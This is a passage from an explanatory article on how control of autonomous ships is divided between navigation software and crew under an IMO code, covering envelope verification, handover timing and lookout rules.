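The Code supports part of this, because IMO's definition of "autonomous" also includes verification under specified conditions. But software only performs a function, and the master stays responsible throughout. People also need a simple, immediate way to override the navigation system that does not depend on that system.

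The premise that somebody can verify the envelope is harder to satisfy. Under the Code, simulation shouldn't replace full-scale testing. But if a ship meets one difficult encounter every 20 days, as in the earlier example, it would need more than 16 years to complete the roughly 300 failure-free encounters needed to show a failure rate below one in a hundred. Ten ships would need about 20 months, as long as nobody changed the software in the meantime. Most of the evidence about rare encounters will therefore have to come from simulation, while full-scale tests can check that the simulator is realistic.

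The software also has to recognise when it has left the envelope, which it can't do if it has misread the traffic.

### Should the holder change with the situation?

The partners in the Polaris study favour this answer. Jaeho Kang of Avikus expects the unmanned bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the Code, and Kei of ABS calls autonomy a continuum rather than a single destination. All of them have a commercial interest in the idea, but it has advantages. Software handles the long, empty stretches in which people do worst, while officers handle the port approaches, which involve pilots and tugs. Officers keep their skills because they do this on every voyage, and the crew is still aboard if a fire breaks out.

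This view overlaps with constrained autonomy, since the software on the ore carrier would also work only within set limits. But under this view, people may keep a function that software could perform, for instance to stay in practice.

Under the Code, only one location may have control at a time, both the ship and the remote centre should show which location has it, and control should not be lost during a transfer. These rules deal well with confusion about who is in charge, but the owner still has to choose the right moment to transfer control.

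Polaris wants to set that boundary using data from its ships, including response times. Suppose the ore carrier travels at 14 knots and has to begin turning at least 4 miles from a small boat drifting ahead. If the officer on call needs ten minutes, the longest emergency response time any master gave in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues, the alarm has to sound at 6.3 miles. If the radar detects the boat only at 5 miles, the officer has just over four minutes. That is enough for the average master in the survey but not for the slowest, so the bridge shouldn't be empty where such boats are common. Response times from today's voyages could also mislead Polaris, because officers already on the bridge respond faster than officers in their cabins.

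The lookout is another obstacle. The Code allows crew on board, remote operators or both together to keep the watch, but does not provide for software to keep it alone. If the bridge is empty while the officer sleeps, the owner needs either a watchkeeper ashore or a flag state that accepts the deviation. A watchkeeper ashore would make the ship safer, but would offset some of the working hours the empty bridge was supposed to save.

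Even so, changing the holder suits a crewed ship on a long ocean passage better than either of the other answers, because the changes are few and mostly predictable. It suits short crossings less well. On the 35-minute trip from Horten to Moss, two five-minute handovers would take up more than a quarter of the voyage, so leaving one agent in control from quay to quay would make more sense.
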